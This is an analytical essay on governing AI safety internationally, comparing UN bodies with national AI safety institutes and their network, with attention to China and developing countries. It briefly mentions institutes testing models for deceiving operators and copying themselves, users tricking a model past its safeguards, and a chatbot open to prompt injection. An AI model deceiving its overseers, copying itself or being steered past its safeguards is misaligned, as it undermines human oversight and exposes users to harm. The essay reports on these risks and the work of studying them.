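# United Nations or national institutes: China, developing countries and the governance of AI safety

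## Two routes for governing AI safety

AI safety governance involves assessing and testing artificial intelligence (AI) for dangerous capabilities and failures, and setting standards and rules to address them. Some of this work has to be international, because companies in a few countries build the most capable models and people nearly everywhere use them. Governments disagree about where to do the international work. One route is the United Nations (UN), where each of the 193 member states has a seat. The other is the network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, along with the institutes themselves. High-income countries set up most of the institutes. China and many developing countries want a larger role for the UN, while the United States and its allies have put most of their effort into the institutes, although US commitment has weakened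 since 2025.

### Five kinds of work under one name

The phrase "AI safety governance" runs together five activities that need quite different things from the body that does them.

Assessing the science means gathering what researchers know about a risk and judging how solid the evidence is. Countries at the first AI summit, in 2023, agreed to a report of this kind. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group. The writers were to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The UN has since set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Such work requires good scientists, chosen in a way that readers trust.

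Testing, which specialists call evaluation, is more demanding. A tester sets a model tasks to find out whether it can break into a computer network or supply expert help with a biological weapon, and whether a user can get around its safeguards. The tester needs access to the model, preferably before release, and sometimes to a version without safeguards. Tests that touch on national security also require secret knowledge, which is why the UK government argued that only governments can run them.

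Setting standards means agreeing on how to do a test or manage a risk, so that results from Tokyo and London can be compared. Most standards are voluntary, though a law can give one force by referring to it. Making and enforcing rules takes legal authority over companies. The European Union (EU) has that authority under its AI Act, and its AI Office can investigate a company and ask for corrective action. Finally, capacity-building means helping a country get the skills, computing power, data, money and institutions it needs to use and govern AI. A country without these will struggle to do any of the rest.

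### The institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain set up the first one. Its government had started a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. According to technology secretary Michelle Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the permanent institute on 26 October. The government launched it on 2 November. The United States had announced its own institute a day earlier. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes a plan to house it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

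Both governments timed their news for the first of the AI summits, a series of government meetings outside the UN:

- Bletchley Park, November 2023: the AI Safety Summit, with the United Kingdom as host.
- Seoul, May 2024: the AI Seoul Summit, with South Korea and the United Kingdom as joint hosts.
- Paris, February 2025: the AI Action Summit, with France as host and India as co-chair.
- New Delhi, February 2026: the AI Impact Summit, with India as host.

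The British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers told it to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its first evaluations were to cover misuse (cyberattacks, chemistry, biology), harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control (a system's ability, for example, to deceive human operators or copy itself without help). Ministers also specified that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and has no responsibility for release decisions.

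In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with mandates limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Among the bodies that governments count as institutes, the EU AI Office is the exception because it both tests models and regulates the market. Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of regulatory power had advantages. A small expert body that can't punish anyone can hire quickly and avoid much of the politics. Companies still had a reason to cooperate, since the government could legislate if they refused.

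National AI safety institutes vary widely in strength. By October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Japan's institute, founded that February, had said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use tests developed elsewhere. Britain had committed about £100 million to its institute up to 2030, while the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

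In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. The new center gained more access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none. Any improvements that companies made as a result were voluntary. By November 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and still received $10 million a year, about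 an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The United States has the most important AI companies in its jurisdiction, but its testing body publishes little of what it learns, which is a problem for any other country hoping to rely on its results.

### The Network and its change of name

US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched the plan for a network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, based on a statement of intent that governments signed there. Italy and Germany had signed and looked like possible members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) records that the United States confirmed Kenya as the last initial member instead. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the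 United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. Kenya is the only member country that is not high-income.

The Network has no authority over its members or over companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists the four priorities of its founding agenda: safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and global inclusion. Members also agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including reproducibility. At the launch, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content and its risks. This included $3.8 million for work in developing countries through USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

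In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts examined Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had made available for anyone to download. They measured its general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers to questions about a given text, and its performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Two more exercises followed in 2025, one in February on languages and cybersecurity and one in July on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The United States did not take part in the July exercise, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which found no later one.

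In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, while the United States had been the first chair. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

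A less flattering explanation is that the Network changed its name for political reasons, and the order of events supports this. Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the same month it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats this as a turn away from safety and toward the priorities of the new American administration. The United States then renamed its institute, and members of the Network later discussed a new name at a meeting in Canada. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the South Korean institute says that the proposal came after the British and American changes and failed because some members opposed it. The Network adopted the change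 five months later. The public record does not show who objected or what changed their minds, so the political explanation is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

It is harder to say whether the work changed along with the name. The joint tests had been about method from the start, so "measurement" describes them well enough. But in 2024 members had wanted a shared basis for risk assessment, and by February 2026 they were listing it as an open question, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, whether evaluations should use "risk models" (theories of how a measured ability could lead to harm) at all. The Network's first best-practice guidance, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. This is useful to anyone who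 tests models, but it does not cover what a government should do when a model does badly.

### What UN bodies can do

Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, but its resolutions do not bind states except on the organisation's internal affairs, such as its budget. A government can therefore vote for a resolution on AI and then ignore it without breaking any law.

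The Assembly adopted two such resolutions in 2024, both without a vote. The March resolution, which the United States drafted, encouraged states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and to narrow the digital gap between countries. The July resolution, which China drafted, called for more international cooperation to help developing countries build AI capacity.

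The Assembly's non-binding resolutions can still have practical effects. The Assembly can create and fund bodies, and in August 2025 it established the Scientific Panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. The Assembly can also start negotiations on a treaty, though a treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would have the same problem if the countries that build them stayed out. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

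The UN's specialised agencies have narrower mandates. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) manages the international use of radio frequencies and develops technical standards for communications, including some for AI. States and companies mostly follow these standards by choice. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, produced a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, and helps governments check how ready they are to apply it. Unlike the British institute, neither agency tests AI models before their release.

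### Who disagrees, and about what

Developing countries negotiate at the UN mainly through the Group of 77 (G77). Seventy-seven states founded it in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members, over two-thirds of the General Assembly. China does not regard itself as a member but aligns itself with the group, and they issue joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China". The G77 is a political bloc with no income test, and its members include rich countries such as Saudi Arabia and Singapore.

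The usual classification by income is the World Bank's, which each July sorts economies by gross national income per person, converted into US dollars at an exchange rate that smooths out short-term swings. In the July 2025 classification, economies above $13,935 counted as high-income, and China was just below that threshold. "Developing countries" here means the low- and middle-income groups. Neither way of sorting countries matches the division between the two routes, since Kenya and Singapore belong to both the G77 and the Network.

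The case for the UN is that the risks of AI fall on every country, so every country should have a say in how they are handled, and only the UN gives every country a seat. The case for national institutes is that the work takes technical skill, access to companies' models and the ability to keep secrets, and that the few governments with all three should go ahead with the work.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are strongest for different kinds of work. Universal membership matters most for making rules and deciding who gets help building capacity, but it does little for a team testing whether a model can design a pathogen. Testing depends more on skill and access, which don't obviously entitle those who have them to write rules for others. Both routes are already active in assessing the science and setting standards. Bengio's report and the UN panel cover much of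 the same evidence, and the Network's guidance is in the same field as the work of the ITU and other standards bodies. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai, has been a further venue since July 2026.

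## Who belongs to the institutes and their network

Critics of the AI safety institutes often call them a rich countries' project. This criticism combines claims about membership (few developing countries are in the Network), agenda (the institutes look for the dangers that worry rich governments) and access (outsiders don't learn what the tests find, and the tests may not cover their languages). Each claim needs its own evidence, because a government could join the Network and still find that nobody examines the AI its citizens use.

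### The ten members

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a July 2026 post by the British institute AISI, lists ten members. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) mistakenly gives eleven.

The table shows each member's World Bank income group and population. The income groups come from ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the Bank's list kept by an American body that accredits pharmacy schools. The populations come from Worldometer, which uses UN estimates. France is a member in its own right and also belongs to the EU, so the table counts its population only once.

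| Member | Income group | Population in 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (27 states, including France) | High | 447.9 |
| United States | High | 349.0 |
| Japan | High | 122.4 |
| United Kingdom | High | 69.9 |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | 58.6 |
| South Korea | High | 51.6 |
| Canada | High | 40.5 |
| Australia | High | 27.2 |
| Singapore | High | 5.9 |
| Total | | 1,173 |

Kenya remained the only exception after the latest update. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries moved up an income group in July 2026 and none moved down, but none of the six belongs to the Network. Kenya stayed in its group, short of the upper-middle-income status it has long wanted, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya yet to reach upper-middle income status in new World Bank classification*.

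The UN projects a world population of 8,301 million on 1 July 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The members' 1,173 million people make up 14.1 percent of that, or 13.4 percent without Kenya. *Where in the EU is the population growing the most?* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the EU's statistical office counts 452 million people in the EU, but using that figure raises the members' share only to 14.2 percent.

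The Network's members are home to nearly four in five people in high-income countries but fewer than one in a hundred people in developing countries. India (1,477 million people) and China (1,413 million) each have a larger population than all the members combined.

Population is a crude basis for membership in a group of testing bodies, because testing depends on skill. But a list based on technical ability would also differ from the current one, because it would include China. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that China holds 69.7 percent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 percent. Patents are a poor measure of ability with frontier models, but it is hard to think of a measure that would rank China below members such as Australia or Kenya.

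It is less clear why so few developing countries take part. Podar, Baffour and colleagues considered the same question about the early AI summits in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written before the Paris summit of February 2025. They are eleven young advocates from national branches of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy. They suggested that the hosts might not have invited these countries, the countries might have lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda might have ignored their concerns.

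Kenya's case suggests that lack of capacity did not have to keep a country out of the Network. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* describes Kenya, Australia and France as having announced institutes when other members had already launched theirs. The founders therefore admitted at least one developing country on the basis of a plan, and could have done the same for others.

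### The count of 118 countries

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the UN itself. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries were party to each:

- the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies (2019)
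- the AI principles of the Group of 20 large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the Group of Seven, or G7 (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 countries in the UN's group of Western European and other states were party to at least one.

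The seven countries party to all seven documents are the members of the G7. No other country could be party to all of them, because one is a statement by G7 ministers. If the advisory body had left that statement out, nine countries would have been party to all the remaining documents, and 118 would still have been party to none.

The exclusions matter more. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 because it was counting initiatives outside the UN. Adding the UNESCO recommendation alone would reduce the 118 to almost zero. The count also leaves out regional agreements, so it doesn't credit the African Union's 55 member states for the Continental AI Strategy that covers them.

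The count also stops in 2024, before the Network existed and before the Paris summit and the New Delhi declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The figure is good evidence that groups of mostly rich countries wrote their AI principles without most of the world. It does not show that 118 governments have no voice in AI governance at all, though people sometimes use it to suggest this. It is also not direct evidence about the institutes, for which the income and population figures are better.

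### What the institutes look for

In a paper for the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the most detailed criticism available of the institutes' agenda. They argue that the institutes examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while nobody examines the ordinary AI systems that already make decisions about people in developing countries. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

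Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government was using to score 3.9 million children for risk, so that local offices could decide which families to help first. The developers had trained it to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. They chose that outcome because the model could predict it best, even though many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme. The model scored 0.94 on a common measure of how well it ranked children by risk, where 1 is perfect. But at the threshold that triggered an alert, it caught only 73 percent of the children who were later separated. A caseworker who thought 0.94 meant the model was right 94 percent of the time would have trusted it too much. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that had ordered it never published it.

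In Brazil, Eticas audited a tool that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. For patients aged 18 to 39, the warnings were right 68 percent of the time for men and 39 percent for women. The tool also missed a disproportionate share of the young women who were in danger. No AI safety institute would have caught these problems, because neither system resembled a frontier model.

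Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge that institutes in rich countries don't check such systems at home either, but argue that other people there do. A 2024 British government study identified 524 firms that supplied AI assurance, services that check whether AI systems work as they should. Where a country has no such industry and no active regulator, the institutes' narrow focus leaves a much bigger gap in oversight.

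This part of the argument is convincing, but some of the details are not. The authors put the institutes' average budget at $10 million, which is the American figure. Britain has committed far more, and Digital Watch reports C$50 million for Canada's institute and €46.5 million in setup funding for the EU AI Office. These sums cover different periods, so any average is almost meaningless.

The authors also say that none of the institutes monitors AI after deployment or holds anyone to account for harm. The EU AI Office is an exception, since it enforces the AI Act. Singapore's institute has partly addressed the authors' concerns. In July 2026 it published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, rather than only the underlying models, but this is still far less than auditing a welfare system in use.

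Their clearest error is to describe the International AI Safety Report, the review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, as the Network's first report. They then treat its focus on frontier models as a sign of the Network's priorities. But the British government commissioned the report in November 2023, a year before the Network's founding meeting, and Digital Watch lists it among the British institute's publications. They also complain that the report gave no directions for research on evaluation in developing countries. Its writers had been told not to make policy recommendations, so we can infer little from the omission.

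There is better evidence about who shapes the Network's agenda. Its first guidance on good practice builds mainly on a document from the American agency NIST. In February NIST (2026) had said that the emerging consensus among members reflected many of its testing center's efforts, and that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Every member presumably advocates for its own country's interests, but the United States has far more to contribute than Kenya. The help that the founding agenda promised to developing countries also depended partly on USAID, which has since closed.

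Eticas did the counting itself and has an interest in the subject, since it carries out the kind of audits it wants others to pay for. Its proposed remedy, however, has little to do with who belongs to the Network. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think auditors appear where somebody pays for audits, so they want the development and philanthropic funders behind much of the AI in these regions to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. If they are right, admitting every country to the Network would not reduce this problem unless the members also changed what they test.

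### Who sees the results

Much of what an institute learns about an unreleased model stays with the institute and the company. Canada's institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for as much transparency as possible about the aims and methods of a test, with "selective disclosure" of the rest. Evaluators would withhold their test material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and what they had learned about getting around a model's safeguards, because such details could help an attacker. Published test questions can also end up in the data used to train the next model, which spoils the test.

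This policy makes sense, but it affects governments unequally. When the British institute finds a weakness in a model, British officials can learn the details, but Nigerian officials deciding whether hospitals should use the same model can see only what is published, if anything.

The main divide is between the few institutes that have agreements with the leading companies and all other governments, including some rich ones and other members of the Network. In November 2024 the British and American institutes, two of the Network's ten members, jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. They examined its biological, cyber and software abilities, and found that people could trick it into giving answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The Network's founding priorities do not commit members to sharing unpublished findings with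 each other, so Kenya, a member, may see little more than its neighbours do.

Podar and colleagues want institutes in rich countries to send full safety evaluation reports to the governments of developing countries before a model goes into use there. Those governments could then point out problems with local languages and conditions. This is probably unrealistic for results on weapons or hacking, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely and companies that give access voluntarily could stop. Results on how well a model works in each language would be much safer to share and, for many governments, more useful. Sharing them still carries some risk, because attackers could learn which languages have weak safeguards.

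Language matters because good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition services in India. All three found that services which did well on Western benchmarks did much worse with Indian faces and voices. Okolo and Raji trace part of the problem to scarce computing power and internet access, which make it harder for researchers to collect and process local data. As a result, AI systems underrepresent local languages and values.

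The Network's joint tests are its best answer to this criticism. The February 2025 exercise covered the most languages, ten in all, including Swahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. These tests also give a member such as Kenya an advantage over richer members, because testers need fluent speakers to judge whether an answer in Swahili is harmful or merely odd.

The exercises were small, though, and did not lead to a service that checks each new model in the world's main languages before release. The Network plans to focus particularly on AI agents in its next guidance, so it may not spend much more time on languages.

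### Institutes in developing countries

Countries outside the Network have begun to set up bodies of their own. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. China launched one shortly before the Paris summit, according to the German research institute GIGA, and there is also a proposal for an African institute. None of these appears on the Network's membership list of July 2026.

Brazil isn't on the list either, and its national AI plan leaves little money for a body on the British scale. The plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than 0.5% of this, or at most about $21 million, goes to all oversight and governance.

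Podar and colleagues propose that rich countries help developing countries found institutes. They want a feasibility study within six months, a detailed plan with funding proposals within a year, and the first practical work by the end of the second year. The existing institutes would work with partners in each region to adapt their safety procedures to local laws, languages and infrastructure. They would also host researchers and officials on fellowships, run joint projects, and agree in advance on how to send experts and equipment if an AI system caused an emergency. Podar and colleagues model these partnerships on the Global Health Security Agenda, through which countries share knowledge and prepare for disease outbreaks.

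The proposal from Podar and colleagues addresses the institutes' agenda as well as their membership. It would also have safety institutes write the rules for auditing AI projects that aid agencies pay for, before those projects start. Galdon Clavell and Magaard ask something similar of funders. One of the two agencies that Podar and colleagues gave as examples was USAID, which has been dismantled.

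The proposal gives little detail on what a new institute would be able to test. A government body in Accra would have no obvious way to make an American company hand over an unreleased model, and it would struggle to match British salaries. A small copy of the British institute would probably achieve very little. But a new institute could test models that anyone can download, and examine systems its own government buys, without special access.

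Some evidence suggests that this cheaper kind of work is possible. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and a German development agency assessed thirteen AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda and a landslide warning system in Rwanda. The assessments were lighter than full audits, yet each one found risks that the developers could act on. For the Ugandan tool, the assessors recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publishing any of it. Both changes cost little early in a project. An assessment of a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India found that its developers had worked hard on the accuracy of its answers but had no organised defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads.

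The developers in these projects willingly shared their code and data. But nobody could make a team follow the advice, and a team that followed all of it gained no certificate and no advantage in bidding for public contracts. A national institute could change that if it had money for staff and some influence over what its government buys. It could start work without waiting to join the Network.

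## The argument for UN leadership, premise by premise

New institutes in developing countries would add testers, but they wouldn't give those countries a say over rules that other governments write. Many governments want the UN to lead so that developing countries have that say, but "lead" is ambiguous. It can mean anything from hosting a meeting to sending inspectors into a laboratory.

### Four meanings of "UN-led"

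The UN could act as:

- a forum, where governments and others meet to compare their rules and argue about them
- a scientific assessor, which gathers the evidence on AI and reports on it
- a coordinator, which gets other bodies to work from a common agenda
- an agency with powers of inspection, which checks whether states and companies keep to agreed rules

A forum requires little of a government beyond sending delegates, while an agency would need access to things that governments and companies guard closely. The UN already has a forum, the Global Dialogue, and a body that makes assessments, the Scientific Panel. It does some coordinating but has no agency for AI.

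Governments that support the UN can want different things from it, as the UN transcript of the Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September 2025 shows. China's vice foreign minister wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and called the Security Council's role in it indispensable. Russia's representative also wanted the UN to coordinate work on AI, but thought the Council was the wrong place because it has only 15 members and too many of them are Western. Pakistan's defence minister wanted AI governance to rest on the UN's legitimacy, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the UN to lead in designing it, but none of the four speakers asked for inspectors.

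The 2024 report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which gave the count of 118 excluded countries, makes the fullest official case for the UN. According to the United Nations, the body's 39 members came from 33 countries, were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations and served in a personal capacity. They proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat as the "glue" between these and other efforts. They also wanted an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund and a framework for sharing data.

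Part of the case for a coordinator was that the UN's own approach to AI was uncoordinated. The advisory body counted 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, such as human rights treaties and labour conventions, 23 of them binding. It found another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Different agencies had written these for their own fields, with no overall strategy.

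The advisory body considered recommending a world AI agency but decided against it. Its consultations suggested that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. States would also have to accept treaty obligations before anyone could verify compliance. People who cite the body's report in support of a world AI agency are therefore citing it for a proposal the body chose not to make.

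### The argument

The argument for UN leadership has four premises:

1. AI risks cross borders.
2. Those who bear a risk should have a say in governing it.
3. Only the UN seats every state.
4. The UN can do the work.

Few supporters argue for all four premises. Claire Melamed, a vice president of the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, gave a short version of the argument in Devex's *Mind the AI gap*. She pointed out that more than 100 countries are shut out of forums such as the G7 and the G20, and that only the UN lets all governments take part. She concluded that the UN must lead the conversation. She doesn't address whether the UN can do the work, but leading a conversation requires only a forum, so she doesn't have to prove much.

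Sumaya Nur Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, before the Bletchley summit of 2023. She urged rich countries to bring developing countries into their talks early. Her reasoning supports the first two premises but doesn't lead to the UN in particular, because a summit host could meet her request by inviting more countries.

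### Do the risks cross borders?

The advisory body called the need for global governance "irrefutable". It reasoned that developers draw minerals and data from many countries and release general-purpose models in nearly all of them, but each country's law stops at its border. A government whose citizens use a foreign model has little influence over how the developer built it. The leading companies often have more direct control over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. The advisory body also feared that competition would tempt governments and companies to cut corners unless they shared some rules.

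But much of the harm is domestic. The Latin American model that scored children for risk affected families in one country, and that country's government could have fixed or scrapped it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that states can deal with bias and ordinary safety problems by applying existing human rights norms and product liability laws. He thinks two things are missing at the global level: red lines against AI that nobody can control or contain, and rules that make an AI system's actions traceable to a person, company or state.

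Even when a risk crosses borders, controlling it may not require every state. Adan sets out this objection fairly. Only a few countries host the leading AI companies, so agreement among them might remove most of the danger.

She replies that the technology spreads as development gets cheaper, knowledge leaks out, and tools appear online for anyone to use. She gives the example of software for designing biological molecules, which needs relatively little computing power. If one country fails to stop the publication of a tool that helps people make biological weapons, every country is exposed. But the advisory body noticed that any given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive. If both trends continue, a small group of states could manage the newest dangers for a while but would keep losing control of the older ones.

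So the premise is true of a limited set of risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is slightly awkward for the UN's supporters, because the AI safety institutes already study these dangers, and critics of the institutes complain that these dangers get too much attention.

### Who should have a say?

At the Security Council debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that new inventions had repeatedly brought suffering to Africa, citing gunpowder and naval technology, which was used to carry Africans into slavery. Few people would defend the way decisions about those technologies were made, and the leading AI companies' products will also affect people who had no part in designing them.

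Still, the premise is vague about what "a say" means. American interest rates affect borrowers in Lagos, who have no vote at the Federal Reserve, and hardly anyone proposes to give them one. A government could accept that it should listen to the people its decisions affect and still refuse them an equal vote.

There is also the practical objection that small groups of similar countries agree more quickly, and others may adopt their rules later. Adan's examples are the EU's data protection law, which many countries have copied, and a global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries.

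She answers by citing two failed agreements, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Major economies led both, and she thinks excluding other countries created mistrust that contributed to their failure. Early exclusion can also lock in terms that discourage countries from joining later. For example, a poorer country could see a treaty to stop the spread of AI technology as a plan to keep it poor.

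Her examples are weaker than her argument. OECD members negotiated the investment agreement among themselves from 1995, and it collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew. The European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after large protests in Europe about internet freedom. Developing countries had good reason to distrust both agreements, but the decisive opposition came from within rich countries. Adan says only that exclusion "seemingly" caused the failures.

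The minimum tax may be a better example for Adan than either. Many African governments were unhappy with a deal that others had largely designed, and in 2023 they won a General Assembly vote to start work on a UN tax convention. The small group's agreement had spread widely, but countries on the edge of the talks still set up a rival process. Adan predicted something similar for AI, warning that China would court countries that the West left out. China has since founded its own AI organisation.

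The premise is about people, but the UN's members are governments. When a government uses AI to watch its critics, it is responsible for the risk and the critics bear it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they don't measure public opinion, and the other groups may not represent ordinary people any better than ministers do. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a delegation's priorities match its population's.

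Taking away a government's seat would not give its citizens one, though. The AI summits also invited governments, and the Network's members are government bodies. The UN's meeting at least admitted civil society groups, academics and companies as well. The second premise is a good reason to consult widely and early, but it doesn't show that each state should have one vote.

### Does the UN seat every state?

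In ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres says the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table". Tanner and colleagues describe the July meeting in Geneva as the first international AI forum at which all 193 member states sat with companies and other groups. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations, so at least 30 member states did not take part in person.

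A more serious exception is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips but has no seat at the UN because China regards it as a province. The United States worked around this in Pax Silica, its own initiative on AI supply chains, where Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. An open General Assembly debate about controlling AI hardware would leave Taiwan out.

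Equal seats also don't give people equal representation. India, the most populous country, and Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, each have one vote in the General Assembly.

These are real defects, but no other body is nearly as inclusive. Only 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the Network is smaller still. Some agreements outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, are open to any country. But the advisory body doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough, and those that sign a finished text have no part in writing it. The third premise is close enough to the truth for the argument to continue.

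### Can the UN do the work?

This premise is easier to defend for some kinds of work than for others. The UN can run a forum, since 163 delegations came to one. It can also produce scientific assessments, since its panel presented a first report at the same meeting. The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The doubts are mostly about whether the UN can do this work fast enough to matter, and whether it could go beyond forums and assessments.

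The easiest complaint to document is that the UN is slow. The Dialogue first met 22 months after member states promised it. According to the panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled at least three times in those 22 months. Progress on autonomous weapons has been even slower. Chesterman notes that states took up the subject under an existing weapons convention in 2014, and that a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. They are still arguing about definitions. Russia's representative told the Security Council that the UN's disarmament bodies had yet to agree on basic terms, and in the same speech argued for keeping the subject in those bodies.

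The UN can move quickly under the right conditions. Chesterman's example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments concluded it under the UN's environment programme only two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A small number of companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, but they have no safer substitute to sell.

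The advisory body's own examples help the case for UN leadership less than its members may have hoped. They praised the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the banking system. The task force's members review each other's compliance, and a country that does badly suffers in reputation. Neither is a UN body; the G7 created the first and the G20 the second. Their UN example was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose standards matter because a country can keep out aircraft that don't meet them.

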